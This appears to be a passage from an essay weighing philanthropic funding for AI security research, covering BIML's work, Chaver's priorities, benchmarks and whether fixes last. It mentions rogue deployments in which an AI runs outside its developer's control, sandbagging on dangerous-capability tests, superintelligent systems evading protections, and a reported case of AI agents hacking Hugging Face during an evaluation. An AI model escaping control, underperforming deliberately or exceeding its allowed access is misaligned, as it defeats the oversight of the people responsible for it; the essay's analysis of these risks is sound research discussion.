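- verifying what computing power is being used for
- getting work safely out of AI systems that nobody fully trusts
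- preventing, detecting and responding to "rogue deployments", in which an AI runs outside its developer's control

Chaver leaves red teaming and tests of hacking ability off her shortlist because they already have a fair amount of money and talent. By her rough count, 70 to 80 people had contributed to such tests, and between one and five had worked on rogue deployments. She does include work close to what BIML did in 2020. Under protecting models from tampering, she lists tracing the origin of training data and threat modelling for sabotage during development. But she has in mind the laboratories building the most powerful models, whereas BIML wrote for any engineer using machine learning.

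### Would companies pay for it anyway?

Businesses lose money when attackers fool their systems, so they have their own reasons to fund security. Cisco's call for research proposals, *Security for Gen AI*, covers poisoned data, backdoors, adversarial inputs and ways to harden models, which is much the same ground as BIML's taxonomy. A philanthropic grant achieves nothing if it pays for work that Cisco would have funded anyway.

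The funder replies that companies neglect important parts of security work. Chaver thinks it highly unlikely that anyone outside the AI safety community will work on securing systems against rogue AI. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) likewise argues that efforts to reduce the risks from AI remain badly underfunded. This argument is convincing for rogue deployments, which few customers are asking anyone to prevent. It is less convincing for design reviews of ordinary machine learning systems, because a bank, for example, has good reason to pay for a review of its own systems.

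A better argument for funding BIML is that it gave its work away. A bank that pays for a general method gets only a small part of the benefit, because its competitors can use the method too. And an AI vendor is unlikely to fund a report calling for its own regulation. These are ordinary reasons for charity that do not depend on any view about advanced AI.

### Will the fixes last?

Open Philanthropy raised this doubt about its own programme in the 2025 call, writing that many safety techniques seem likely to break down as AI becomes more capable, because they rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely. Some fixes don't last even against today's attackers. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, told Goldman (2026, *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*) that no finite set of guardrails holds against every adversarial prompt, so defenders have to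 keep finding and patching new weaknesses.

One reason is that methods and people can outlast particular fixes. BIML ranked a different risk first in 2024 than in 2020, but it could reuse its method of dividing a system into parts. Chaver adds that this sort of security depends less on how an AI works than some other safety research does. For example, a rule that no single program may both request and approve a payment is useful whatever kind of model makes the request. She also thinks security matters most if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has solved alignment. She considers it a reasonable objection that a truly superintelligent system would get around any protection, in which case security could at best delay the danger.

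According to Coefficient Giving, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Containing a program and keeping intruders out are everyday security problems, but these intruders were AI agents working together, which is what people worried about the long-term risks of AI had feared.

Better security can also have drawbacks. Chaver mentions that it might concentrate power, and BIML's own work raises a version of this problem. BIML wants vendors to open the black box to regulators, but protecting a model's weights means giving as few people as possible access to them. A vendor can disclose its data sources without handing over the weights, but if a regulator needs to examine the model itself, that access creates another way it could leak.

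### Do the benchmarks measure security?

BIML argued in *No Security Meter for AI* that benchmarks don't measure how secure an AI system is. McGraw had already told Goldman in April 2026 that they tend to test an AI's skill at security tasks instead.

This criticism does not apply to the grants to New York University, Straumli and the others, because those tests are meant to measure hacking ability. A high score is a sign that the model could be dangerous if misused.

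However, BIML's complaints about benchmark quality also apply to hacking tests. If the answers have leaked into the training data, a model may look more dangerous than it is. Underestimating the danger is worse for a funder concerned with catastrophe. The 2025 call covers one way this could happen, "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

Another of Tramèr's grants comes closer to measuring security itself. Open Philanthropy's *ETH Zurich LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark* describes a $130,000 grant for a test of whether LLM agents can design attacks that beat defences from the academic literature. A successful attack is evidence of the agent's skill and proves that the defence has a flaw. If the agent fails, the defence may be sound, or the agent may not be good enough yet.
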